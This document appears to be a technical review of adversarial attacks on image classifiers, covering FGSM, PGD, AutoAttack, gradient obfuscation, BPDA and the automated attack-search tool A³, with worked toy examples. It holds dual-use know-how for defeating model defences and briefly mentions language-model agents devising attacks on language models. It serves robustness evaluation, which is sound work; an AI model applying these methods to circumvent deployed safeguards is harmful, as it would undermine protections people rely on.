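# Automatic Composition of Adversarial Attacks from Reusable Parts

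## Why a defence must be tested with an attack made for it

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The input is usually an image. For example, an attacker shifts the colour values of a photograph's pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice, and a classifier that had labelled the photograph correctly now names a different object. Most proposed defences train the model on adversarial examples, add a detector that rejects suspicious inputs, or clean the input before classifying it. Few have lasted, and in *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective.

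Write $x$ for the original input, $y$ for its correct label and $f$ for the classifier. A changed input $x'$ is adversarial when

$$f(x') \neq y \quad\text{and}\quad d(x', x) \le \epsilon .$$

The perturbation bound $\epsilon$ is the largest change the attacker may make, and $d$ is the distance that measures the change. Image papers mostly use the $\ell_\infty$ distance, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a common bound is $8/255$, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

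The bound is one part of the threat model, which states what the attacker knows, what they may change and what they are trying to achieve. The attacker is usually assumed to know a lot. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) advises giving the attacker full knowledge of the model and its defence (a "white-box" attacker), following the old cryptographic principle that security should not depend on a secret algorithm. A "black-box" attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs.

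Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

### FGSM and PGD

A classifier gives each class a raw score, called a logit, and picks the class with the highest score. An attack tries to cause an error by optimising a loss $L$, a single number computed from the logits and the correct label. Most attacks start from the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability, computed from the logits, that the model gives the correct class. Developers train a model by adjusting its weights to reduce this loss, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels to increase it. To decide how to change each pixel, the attacker uses the gradient $\nabla_x L$, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel's value rises.

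Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big).$$

FGSM moves every pixel by the full $\epsilon$, up where the gradient of the loss is positive and down where it is negative. In a toy example, an image has three pixels, $x = (0.50,\ 0.20,\ 0.70)$, and a two-class model gives the correct class a lead of $3 - 4x_1 + 3x_2 - 2x_3$ over its rival. The lead at $x$ is 0.20, so the model classifies the image correctly. The loss rises as the lead shrinks, so the signs of its gradient are $(+,-,+)$. With $\epsilon = 0.03$, FGSM produces $(0.53,\ 0.17,\ 0.73)$, where the lead is −0.07 and the model is wrong.

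The lead fell by $0.03 \times (4+3+2) = 0.27$, the sum of the contributions from every pixel. Goodfellow and colleagues explain the vulnerability of real image models in the same way. With $n$ pixels and weights of average size $m$, the score can shift by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the number of pixels even when $\epsilon$ is fixed.

Real networks are only roughly linear, and a gradient computed at $x$ can mislead a short distance away. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, therefore relied on projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient each time. (Despite the name, the attacker climbs the loss.)

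$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and the projection $\Pi$ moves any pixel that has left the allowed range back to its edge. In the toy example with $\alpha = 0.02$, the first step gives $(0.52,\ 0.18,\ 0.72)$. The second would reach $(0.54,\ 0.16,\ 0.74)$, but the projection returns it to $(0.53,\ 0.17,\ 0.73)$, which matches the FGSM result because the toy model is linear. On a curved loss, the sign of the gradient for some pixel may flip between steps, and PGD can then reverse that pixel's direction, while FGSM takes only one step. Attackers usually run PGD from several random starting points inside the allowed range.

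Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They also trained networks on adversarial examples made with PGD (adversarial training) and reported 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. That result has held up fairly well; a stronger test in 2020 measured 44% for their model. But their conjecture assumes that the gradient carries useful information, which is not true of many later defences.

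### What a failed attack proves

Let $R$ be the true robust accuracy, the share of test inputs for which no allowed change causes an error. Researchers can rarely compute $R$, except for certified defences, which come with a mathematical guarantee. A test instead measures $R_a$, the share of inputs that the model still gets right under one particular attack $a$. Every error the attack finds is real, but it may miss others, so $R_a \ge R$. If the attack finds no adversarial examples, $R_a$ equals the model's ordinary accuracy, while $R$ may be anywhere between zero and that figure.

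Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works, while the attacker needs only one that does. Random tests are little help, since a million of them have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a failure that occurs on one input in a billion. Carlini and colleagues also put little weight on existing attacks run at default settings, because people tuned those attacks and settings on earlier defences and a new defence may defeat them for incidental reasons. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that researchers still test most defences against prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in text that a language-model agent reads) with a fixed set of hand-written attacks.

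### Gradient obfuscation

A defence obfuscates gradients when it makes them missing, random or misleading without making the model robust. PGD then fails to find adversarial examples even though they exist, so the model looks robust. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on this effect. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly, within the threat model chosen in each defence's paper.

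Some defences damaged the gradient by including a step with no usable derivative, such as rounding. Others added randomness at test time, so a single gradient reflected only one random draw. A few passed the input through such a long chain of computation that the gradient vanished or exploded during backpropagation.

Thermometer encoding shows how much a weak attack can overstate a defence's robustness. It replaces each pixel value with a row of binary digits, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually changes no digits, so the gradient is useless. The encoding's inventors wrote their own attack on the digits, also used it for adversarial training, and reported 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon = 0.031$. Athalye and colleagues reproduced this result, then wrote an attack that kept the encoding when running the model forward but replaced it with a smooth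 ramp when computing gradients. Accuracy fell to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding kept 47%, so adding the encoding had made the model less robust.

The original evaluation contained a clue. Adversarial examples made on a different model, without access to the defended one's internals, cut accuracy to 67%, while an attack with full access cut it only to 80%. Full access should make an attack at least as effective, and Athalye and colleagues list the reverse result among five warning signs of obfuscated gradients. The others are one-step attacks that beat iterative ones, attacks with no limit on the change that still fall short of 100% success, random sampling that finds adversarial examples where gradients find none, and success rates that do not rise as $\epsilon$ grows. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022)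 argues that these signs do not cover every case of obfuscation, so a defence that shows none of them may still have the problem, although researchers had begun to treat that result as an all-clear.

### Attacks built by an expert

Athalye and colleagues instead asked for an adaptive attack, which is built after the defence is complete, uses knowledge of how the defence works, and is restricted only by the threat model. Researchers took up this advice. Almost no defence papers included an adaptive attack in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) then circumvented thirteen recent defences, almost all of which had already been tested with adaptive attacks in their own papers. Accuracy always dropped well below the published figure, though not always to zero.

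Their paper mostly describes their method. They searched each defence's paper and code for reasons the original attack might have failed, then tested those guesses with simple attacks. They then wrote a loss suited to gradient descent, chose an algorithm to optimise it, and repeated the process using what they had learned.

One of the thirteen, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Its designers meant it to disrupt gradients, and reported 50% robust accuracy for an adversarially trained version. Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps instead of the original 40, but the loss fluctuated without increasing. They plotted the loss close to some test images and found flat plateaus separated by sudden jumps, so a gradient described only the plateau where it was computed. To cover a wider area, they estimated each gradient by averaging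 across 20,000 random perturbations. After 100 steps, this attack reduced accuracy to 0.16%.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded from the thirteen cases that adaptive attacks "cannot" be automated. Their support is partly empirical, since no single strategy would have worked on all the defences. They also give an informal "no-free-lunch" argument that, for any proposed attack, someone can build a defence that blocks it and is still not robust. This applies to search procedures too, because a program that takes in a model and returns adversarial examples is itself a single attack. The argument seems to rule out a program that settles every case, but it doesn't address the practical question of how many published defences would escape a good program. Another of their observations weighs against their conclusion: the technical tools for breaking all thirteen defences already existed, and the earlier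 evaluators had gone wrong in choosing and using them.

### AutoAttack's fixed ensemble

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, raised a different problem, that even researchers who tried to follow the published guidelines were producing poor evaluations. They blamed the lack of any test that worked without fresh tuning for each defence. They therefore proposed AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks that is run unchanged on every defence.

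- APGD-CE is a version of PGD on the cross-entropy loss that sets its own step size. It starts at $2\epsilon$. At fixed checkpoints it halves the step and returns to the best point so far, if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss or if the best loss has stopped improving.
- Targeted APGD-DLR uses the same optimiser but aims at nine wrong classes in turn, with a loss that stays the same when the logits are all multiplied by a constant.
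- Targeted FAB looks for the smallest change that produces an error, where PGD looks for the most damaging change within $\epsilon$.
- Square Attack is black-box. It makes up to 5,000 queries in a random search and never uses a gradient.

An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds on it. Over $N$ test images the reported figure is

$$R_{\text{AutoAttack}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{a}\ \mathbf{1}\big[f(a(x_i)) = y_i\big],$$

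where $a$ runs over the four attacks and the bracket counts 1 when the model is still correct. The result can never be higher than that of the best single attack, and it is lower whenever different attacks succeed on different images.

Testing with a variety of attacks matters because a single attack can greatly overestimate robustness. On one CIFAR-10 defence with a published robust accuracy of 31.4%, accuracy was 89.5% under the cross-entropy attack APGD-CE, 35.8% under Square Attack, and zero under each of the two targeted attacks. An evaluator using only APGD-CE would have judged the model close to invulnerable. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one of 49 models without random components. The gap exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight.

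Croce and Hein offered their ensemble, AutoAttack, as a "minimal test" for new defences, not as the ultimate attack. It is still commonly used; *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes it as a popular benchmark and relies on it. Its weakness is that it is not tailored to the defence under test. Tramèr and colleagues note that AutoAttack had been run on four of the thirteen defences they studied and had only partly succeeded on two that they broke completely. It also cannot be applied directly to defences that detect adversarial examples and refuse to classify them.

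### The proposal to search

An expert's attack fits the defence, but it takes skilled labour and depends on what that expert knows. In *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) noticed that experts who adapt an existing attack such as PGD repeatedly do three things: tune its settings, such as the number of steps; replace components of the model that obstruct the attack, such as a randomising layer; and change the loss. They built a tool, Adaptive AutoAttack or A³, that treats base attacks, settings, replacements and losses as reusable building blocks and automatically searches for a combination that works on the given model. (A different tool, from *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022), has almost the same name.) Yao and colleagues tried A³ on 24 defences, and on ten of them it found clearly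 stronger attacks than AutoAttack did. They claimed to automate part of the expert's work, the slow trial and error. They left it to people to invent new kinds of attack and add missing blocks to the library, and in 2021 they considered truly new attacks out of reach for a fully automated method. Since then, *Claudini* (2026) has described language-model agents that devised new algorithms for attacking language models, which outperformed more than thirty existing ones.

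## Defining success and choosing which attacks and settings to include

Before A³ can search for an attack, it needs a score to maximise, and that score depends on what counts as success. Yao and colleagues write the objective as

$$\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[c(f, x', x)\big] \quad\text{where}\quad x' = a(x, f)\ \text{ and }\ d(x', x) \le \epsilon .$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the search space, the set of all attacks that the available building blocks can form, and $a$ is one of those attacks. The criterion $c$ is 1 when the attack succeeds on an image and 0 when it fails, so the expectation is the share of images on which $a$ succeeds. Maximising that share minimises the measured robust accuracy $R_a$. Even the best attack in $\mathcal{A}$ gives only an upper limit on the true robust accuracy $R$, and how close that limit is to $R$ depends on which blocks the library contains.

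For an ordinary classifier, $c$ is 1 when the model's prediction for $x'$ differs from its prediction for $x$. Strictly, the prediction for $x'$ should be compared with the correct label, but the two tests are equivalent here because A³ first drops every image that the model already gets wrong.

The objective also needs a threat model. A³'s attacker has full access to the implementation, including every layer and operation, at inference, when the finished model classifies new inputs. The attacker does not know the training data or algorithm. Yao and colleagues chose this threat model because A³ has to attack an unfamiliar implementation without an expert's help, and training details are hard or impossible to recover from the implementation alone. Tramèr and colleagues, by contrast, read each defence's paper before attacking it. If a weakness is easiest to see in how the developers trained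 the model, a person might find it sooner than A³ would.

### Defences that reject inputs

Some defences add a detector $g$, which accepts an input ($g = 1$) or rejects it ($g = 0$). Against these, A³ counts an attack as successful only if the classifier makes an error and the detector accepts the input.

Robust accuracy needs a new definition too, because a detector also rejects some harmless images. A³ takes its definition from Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, which measures the robust test error:

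$$\text{Rerr} = \frac{\sum_{n} \max_{\,d(x',x_n)\le\epsilon,\ g(x')=1} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x') \neq y_n\big]}{\sum_{n} \max_{\,d(x',x_n)\le\epsilon} \mathbf{1}\big[g(x') = 1\big]}$$

The numerator counts the images with an allowed version that gets past the detector and fools the classifier, and the denominator counts all images with an allowed version that gets past the detector. Robust accuracy is $1 - \text{Rerr}$. If there is no detector, $g$ is always 1 and the formula gives the ordinary error rate under attack.

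Nobody can check every allowed version of an image, so the test checks only the original and the version the attack produced. Suppose a model classifies 100 unchanged images correctly and its detector accepts 98 of them. One attack fools the classifier on 40 of the 98, but the detector accepts only 15 of those 40 altered images, so the error is 15/98, or 15.3%. Another attack fools the classifier on 25 images and gets 20 of them past the detector, for an error of 20.4%. The second attack is stronger, although a test that ignored the detector would rank it far below the first.

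The error from this two-version calculation can be too low, although Yao and colleagues describe it as an upper bound. Their description holds only for the denominator, where checking fewer versions can make the count too small and the error too high. The numerator also shrinks whenever the attack misses an adversarial example, which lowers the measured error.

A detector could score very well by rejecting almost everything. Stutz and colleagues prevent this by setting the detector's threshold before any attack runs, using only unchanged images, so that the detector rejects at most 1% of the images the classifier labels correctly. The detector rejects an input when the classifier's highest class probability falls below this threshold.

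A weakness of A³ is that none of its base attacks takes the detector into account. Each one pushes the classifier towards an error, and A³ uses the detector only to score the results. The search can favour attacks that happen to get past the detector, but it cannot aim an attack at it. Yao and colleagues call this a "zero knowledge" setting, although their threat model gives the attacker full access to the implementation. Stutz and colleagues attacked their own defence more directly, by maximising the model's confidence in a wrong class, since low confidence triggers a rejection.

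### Defences that behave randomly

Other defences make random choices at test time, such as rotating each image by a random angle. The same altered image may then fool the model on one run but not the next. For these defences, Yao and colleagues evaluate the adversarial examples ten times and report the mean, so an image that fools the model on three runs out of ten counts as roughly 0.3 of an error.

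Averaging over the ten runs makes it less likely that a model's random errors will be counted as a successful attack. If one wrong run were enough to count an image as broken, a model that errs at random on 5% of runs for that image would meet the criterion about 40% of the time ($1 - 0.95^{10}$), even if the attack had no effect.

### The eight base attacks

A³ has eight base attacks, and each comes with a range of settings that the search may try.

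| Base attack | Type | Main settings and their ranges |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Single-step | 1–10,000 repeats |
| PGD | Iterative gradient | 20–200 steps; step size 0.001–1 times $\epsilon$ |
| APGD | Iterative gradient | 20–500 steps; share of steps that must raise the loss, 0.5–0.9 |
| DeepFool | Minimum-distance | No settings of its own, apart from the loss |
| C&W | Minimum-distance | 20–200 steps; learning rate 0.0001–0.01; 5–25 rounds of binary search |
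| FAB | Minimum-distance | 10–200 steps; how far to overshoot the boundary and how far to step back |
| NES | Gradient-free | 20–80 steps; 400–4,000 samples per gradient estimate |
| Square Attack | Gradient-free | 1,000–8,000 queries; first square covers 50–90% of the image |

Several attacks have settings for whether to begin at a random point inside the bound, how often to repeat the attack, and how many random runs of the model to average when computing a gradient. A time limit, between 0.5 and 3 seconds per image in most of the experiments, stops attacks that run too long. Yao and colleagues chose ranges wide enough to include each attack's default values. For a few settings, such as PGD's step size, the search samples on a logarithmic scale, which gives values between 0.001 and 0.01 the same weight as values between 0.1 and 1.

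The minimum-distance attacks look for the smallest change that causes an error, and A³ counts the result as a success only if that change is no larger than $\epsilon$. DeepFool treats the classifier as linear near the current image, makes the shortest move that would put the image in another class under that approximation, and repeats until the prediction changes. C&W, named after Carlini and Wagner, minimises the size of the change plus a penalty for leaving the prediction correct, and uses a binary search to set the penalty's weight. FAB also uses a linear estimate of the boundary between classes, but keeps pulling the altered image back towards the original.

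### How APGD adjusts its step size

APGD starts with a step size of $2\epsilon$, the full width of a pixel's allowed range, so it can explore widely before the halvings described in the previous section make the search more local. The total number of steps determines the checkpoints at which it may halve the step size. In a run of 100 steps, they fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the checks become more frequent as the search narrows.

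The attack halves its step size when the best loss has stopped improving, but only if the step size did not change at the previous checkpoint. Each update adds three quarters of the new move to a quarter of the previous one, which keeps the large early steps from changing direction too abruptly.

Croce and Hein compared APGD with PGD at seven fixed step sizes, from $2\epsilon$ down to $\epsilon/100$, on adversarially trained models. PGD's loss levelled off early at almost every step size, and making the steps very small did not help. APGD reached a higher loss every time. Given more iterations, APGD spends longer exploring, so its loss rises more slowly but ends higher.

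In a wider comparison with the cross-entropy loss, APGD did better than the best of six PGD variants on 32 of 43 models. Most of the exceptions were models with obfuscated gradients, where PGD did best with a constant step of $2\epsilon$. A good automatic rule can therefore still lose to an unusual fixed step size on such models, which supports A³'s choice to keep plain PGD in the library and search over its step size.

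### Attacks that need no gradient

NES and Square Attack need only the model's output scores, so a defence that breaks the gradient calculation does not stop them directly.

NES, short for natural evolution strategies, estimates the gradient from queries and then takes PGD steps. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, introduced this version of the attack. Let $F$ be the score that the attacker wants to raise. NES draws $n$ random noise patterns $u_i$, each the size of the image, and adds a small multiple $\sigma$ of each pattern to the image and then subtracts it:

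$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[F(x + \sigma u_i) - F(x - \sigma u_i)\big]\,u_i .$$

If adding a pattern raises the score more than subtracting it does, it gets a positive weight in the sum. Suppose the attacker wants to reduce the correct class's lead in the three-pixel example from the previous section. The true gradient is then $(4, -3, 2)$. The pattern $u = (1, -1, 0)$ gets a weight of $4 + 3 = 7$ and contributes $(7, -7, 0)$, which has the right sign for the first two pixels. Other patterns supply the sign for the third, and errors from individual patterns tend to cancel.

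Because NES compares the score at points some distance apart, it can detect a general slope that the exact gradient misses. Tramèr and colleagues relied on the same effect when they averaged over 20,000 perturbations to defeat k-winners-take-all. But NES requires many model evaluations. In 99.2% of attempts, Ilyas and colleagues made a classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, output a randomly chosen class, but the median attempt took 11,550 queries. At the lowest settings in A³'s range, NES needs at least 8,000 model evaluations per image. In individual trials on one model, with a limit of half a second per image, Yao and colleagues found that NES ran out of time.

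Square Attack does not estimate a gradient at all. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, start by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each shifted by $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ in every colour channel. The attack then repeats a simple loop:

1. Pick a square at a random position.
2. Choose a random sign for each colour channel and shift the channel by $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ throughout the square.
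3. Query the model, and keep the change only if it reduces the correct class's lead over its closest rival.

The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. On a 32-pixel-wide CIFAR-10 image, a first square covering half the image is 23 pixels across, and the last squares are single pixels. Andriushchenko and colleagues use squares because image classifiers commonly apply small square filters across an image. They use full shifts of $\epsilon$ because successful $\ell_\infty$ attacks usually change nearly every pixel by the maximum amount.

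### Why weak attacks stay in the library

Yao and colleagues keep FGSM and DeepFool, although stronger attacks have long existed, for two reasons. First, a weak attack sometimes gets past a detector because it is weak. On one detector defence, the search selected PGD with a simple loss that only lowers the correct class's score, and the resulting errors were not confident enough for the detector to flag. Second, they wanted to avoid deciding in advance which attacks would be useful, so that anyone can add a new attack and use the search to find out when it helps.

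The example only partly supports the first reason, because that attack used PGD as its base and its weakness came from its loss. In the attack sequences that Yao and colleagues list for their 24 defences, FGSM, DeepFool and C&W appear only as second or third attacks. Some of those choices were arbitrary, because no candidate broke any of the remaining images.

Keeping such attacks does little harm, though. Yao and colleagues added eight useless attacks, which pick a random point within the bound, and four dummy losses, making the search space four times as large. With the usual 64 trials for each attack in the sequence, average robust accuracy on eight defences rose from 9.96% to 10.30%, meaning the search found slightly weaker attacks. Raising the number of trials to 96 brought the average back to 9.97%.

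The evidence for keeping a varied library is stronger than the evidence for keeping any particular weak attack. Stutz and colleagues ran seven attacks with 84 restarts in total on models trained to read house numbers. On an ordinary adversarially trained model, the best single run produced an error of 52.1%, and all the runs together produced 56.0%. On their own detector defence, the best single run produced only 23.6%, compared with 39.1% for all the runs together. An evaluator who had picked one attack would have come reasonably close to the combined error on the first model but fallen far short of it on the second.

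### What tuning the settings gains

To measure how much tuning the settings helps, Yao and colleagues ran a smaller experiment with four base attacks (FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and C&W). They kept the losses from the original software libraries. For each of nine defences, they compared the best result from any of the four attacks at default settings with the best result after a search over the settings.

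The tuned attacks reduced robust accuracy by a further 5.5 percentage points on average, but the gains varied widely. On one defence, tuned PGD lowered robust accuracy from 35.0% to 17.3%, and on k-winners-take-all it fell from 25.4% to 14.7%. On three others, including Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained model (47.1% to 47.0%), the gain was 0.3 points or less.

Tuning also changed which attack was best. PGD was the best of the four attacks on four defences at default settings and on seven after tuning. On an adversarially trained version of k-winners-take-all, the best default attack was FGSM, which takes only one step. Athalye and colleagues list a one-step attack beating iterative ones as a warning sign of gradient obfuscation. Tuned PGD then beat FGSM on this defence, so poor settings had contributed to FGSM's lead.

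The winning versions of PGD typically took 60 or more steps of about $0.1\epsilon$, while the library default was 40 steps of $\epsilon/40$. With the default settings, a pixel can move at most $\epsilon$ in total. If it starts at a random point near one end of its allowed range, it cannot reach the other end, which is almost $2\epsilon$ away. The tuned attack can move a pixel $6\epsilon$ or more, which leaves room to reverse direction several times. The 5.5 points reflect both the better settings and the extra computation they require.

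These figures do not always fit with A³'s main results, although both sets report robust accuracy. On one defence that randomly transforms its inputs, tuning gave 8.4%, while the main search gave 12.14%, even though the main search had twice as many base attacks and a choice of losses. Three runs of the main search all gave between 12.1% and 12.7%, so variation between those runs does not account for the gap, and Yao and colleagues do not explain it. Comparing figures within one set is therefore safer than comparing them across the two.

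### Tuning a single attack in depth

Later work explored settings more thoroughly for one attack at a time. *HO-FMN* (Mura, Floris and colleagues, 2024) tuned the fast minimum-norm attack (FMN), which looks for the smallest change that causes an error. As it runs, FMN adjusts its bound on the size of the change, shrinking it by a few per cent when the current image is adversarial and enlarging it when it is not. Between these adjustments, it takes gradient steps on the pixels.

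Mura and colleagues made three parts of FMN interchangeable: the loss, the optimiser that turns gradients into steps, and the schedule that reduces the step size. An earlier version, *Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization* (2023), did the same. Three losses and four combinations of optimiser and schedule give twelve configurations, each with further numerical settings to tune.

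They tune each configuration with Bayesian optimisation, using 32 trials. The first eight trials are spread across the possible settings. A statistical model then predicts the scores of untried settings, with an uncertainty for each. Each later trial tests settings whose predicted score is good or highly uncertain, and its result updates the model. The score is the median size of the smallest adversarial change, so lower is better. On a batch of 128 images, the 32 trials took 263 seconds, including only 23 seconds to choose the settings. At that rate, tuning all twelve configurations would take a little under an hour.

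They tested the tuned attacks on separate images, using nine robust CIFAR-10 models and three ImageNet models. For each CIFAR-10 model, they ran the three best configurations. The best of these lowered robust accuracy 2 to 4 points further than default FMN did. It also beat the better of two APGD versions on seven of the nine models.

That margin over APGD is smaller than it sounds. The configuration that tuning ranked first beat APGD on four CIFAR-10 models, tied on one and lost on four. The tests used 1,000 images, so a difference of 0.1 points, as on one of the seven wins, is a single image. The choice of score may partly explain these results. The median adversarial change on these models was around 0.05, well above the bound of 8/255 (about 0.031) used in the comparison, so the attacks were tuned for a different distance from the one tested. On ImageNet, the top-ranked configuration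 beat APGD on all three models, by 0.5 to 1.1 points. Mura and colleagues did not compare their attack with the full AutoAttack ensemble because they considered four attacks against one unfair.

A clearer advantage of FMN is that one run gives robust accuracy at every bound $\epsilon$, because it records how large a change each image needed. APGD needs a new run for each bound. Mura and colleagues adapted APGD to look for the smallest change by trying successive bounds. This version took 18 to 20 seconds on a batch that FMN finished in about five, and its median change was slightly larger.

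Mura and colleagues also say, mistakenly, that A³ does not optimise its attacks' settings; its search covers the ranges in the table above. HO-FMN tunes in more depth, running 32 trials on every configuration of one attack, while A³ divides its trials among eight attacks. Tuning can also help the defender. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) examines how a model's training settings, such as its learning rate and batch size, affect its robustness to black-box attacks.

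### Differences between implementations

A library of base attacks contains specific implementations, and two implementations of the same attack may behave very differently. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony et al., 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks on nine image models. It ran each implementation at its default settings and allowed at most 2,000 passes through the model per image, counting forward and backward passes separately.

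Their score, which they call optimality, covers a whole range of bounds. For each attack $a$, they plot robust accuracy against $\epsilon$ and measure the area $A_a$ under the curve. A strong attack makes the curve fall quickly, so its area is small. They then build a reference curve, with area $A_*$, by taking for each image the smallest adversarial change that any of the implementations found. The score on one model is

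$$\xi_a = \frac{\rho\,\epsilon_0 - A_a}{\rho\,\epsilon_0 - A_*},$$

where $\rho$ is the model's accuracy on unchanged images and $\epsilon_0$ is the bound at which the reference curve reaches zero. An attack that matches the reference on every image scores 100%, and one that never succeeds within $\epsilon_0$ scores zero. The final score is an average over models.

For $\ell_\infty$ attacks on CIFAR-10, the two versions of APGD ranked first, with 97.6% and 97.5%. FGSM scored 62.9% and one version of DeepFool 46.8%. No attack that ranked first used a fixed step size, which agrees with Croce and Hein's case for APGD. None reached 100%, so even the best attack missed smaller changes that others found. Because scores are averaged over models, an attack that does very well on one defence but poorly on most can still score low, so a low score is a weak reason to remove an attack from a library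 like A³'s. The benchmark leaves out gradient-free attacks such as NES and Square Attack.

Scores sometimes differed more between versions of the same attack than between different attacks. On ImageNet, APGD's original code scored 39.1% and a version from another library scored 97.0%. Cinà and colleagues noticed that the original used the cross-entropy loss by default, while the other used the DLR loss from AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, the version in the ART library scored 77.5%, about 20 points below the original. ART restarted the attack five times by default, which used up the allowed passes before the attack could try smaller changes. Cinà and colleagues also found five programming errors, some of which made attacks crash.

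A³ searches over the loss and the number of repeats, which gives it some protection against bad defaults, but it cannot repair faulty or inefficient code. It takes DeepFool from the Foolbox library and C&W from ART. Both versions were among the five lowest-scoring $\ell_\infty$ attacks on CIFAR-10 in AttackBench, although A³ used releases from several years earlier. A³ never puts DeepFool or C&W first, which could therefore be due to the software as much as the method.

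## Replacing the parts of a model that block gradients

Tuning an attack's settings does not help if the gradient is zero or points the wrong way. A³ includes gradient-free attacks, which avoid this problem. It can also attack a surrogate model, an altered copy of the defended model that is easier to attack.

### How one operation stops a gradient attack

Suppose a defence applies an operation $q$ to the image before the classifier $f$ receives it. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is

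$$\nabla_x L\big(f(q(x)), y\big) = J_q(x)^{\top}\, \nabla_z L\big(f(z), y\big)\Big|_{z = q(x)} ,$$

where the matrix $J_q$ holds the derivatives of $q$'s outputs with respect to the pixels. Backpropagation computes this product from right to left, starting at the loss and multiplying by the derivatives of one operation after another. If $J_q$ is zero, the whole product is zero, however informative the classifier's own gradient is.

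Rounding blocks gradients because its output is constant between jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. JPEG compression converts blocks of pixels into amounts of coarse and fine detail, then rounds those amounts. The output of thermometer encoding is also constant between its thresholds.

A smooth layer added at the output can still mislead an attacker. In a toy two-class model, let $m$ be the correct class's lead over the other class, and let an added layer replace it with $m/(1+m^2)$. This preserves the sign of $m$, so the model's predictions stay the same. But when $m$ is above 1, the new value falls as the true lead grows. If an attacker moves $m$ from 3 to 4, the output drops from 0.30 to 0.24, which looks like progress even though the image is now further from being misclassified.

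### Backward-pass differentiable approximation

Athalye and colleagues deal with such operations using backward-pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker picks a smooth stand-in $s$ that behaves roughly like $q$. The forward pass still uses the true $q$, but the backward pass uses the derivatives of $s$:

$$\nabla_x L\big(f(q(x)), y\big) \approx J_s(x)^{\top}\, \nabla_z L\big(f(z), y\big)\Big|_{z = q(x)} .$$

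Many defences clean up an image while changing it very little, so $q(x) \approx x$. This makes the identity function $s(x) = x$ a natural stand-in for $q$. Its derivative is 1, so the attacker computes the classifier's gradient at the processed image $q(x)$ and applies it directly to the original pixels.

As an example, we add a defence to the three-pixel model from the first section, where the correct class's lead is $3 - 4x_1 + 3x_2 - 2x_3$. The defence rounds every pixel to the nearest 0.05. At $x = (0.50,\ 0.20,\ 0.70)$ the true gradient is zero, so PGD never moves. With the identity as the stand-in for rounding, the signs of the loss gradient are $(+,-,+)$, the same as without the defence. With $\epsilon = 0.03$ and a step size of 0.02, PGD then proceeds as follows.

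| | Attacker's image | After rounding | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.50, 0.20, 0.70) | (0.50, 0.20, 0.70) | 0.20 |
| Step 1 | (0.52, 0.18, 0.72) | (0.50, 0.20, 0.70) | 0.20 |
| Step 2 | (0.53, 0.17, 0.73) | (0.55, 0.15, 0.75) | −0.25 |

The first step doesn't change the model's output, because every pixel rounds back to its old value. The second step pushes all three pixels past a rounding threshold, and the model makes an error. BPDA usually takes more steps than an attack with exact gradients because its gradients are only approximate.

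The attack works better when the forward pass keeps the true operation. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in on both passes, the attack was many times less effective against thermometer encoding and failed completely against PixelDefend, a defence that uses an image-generating model to move each input towards more typical images.

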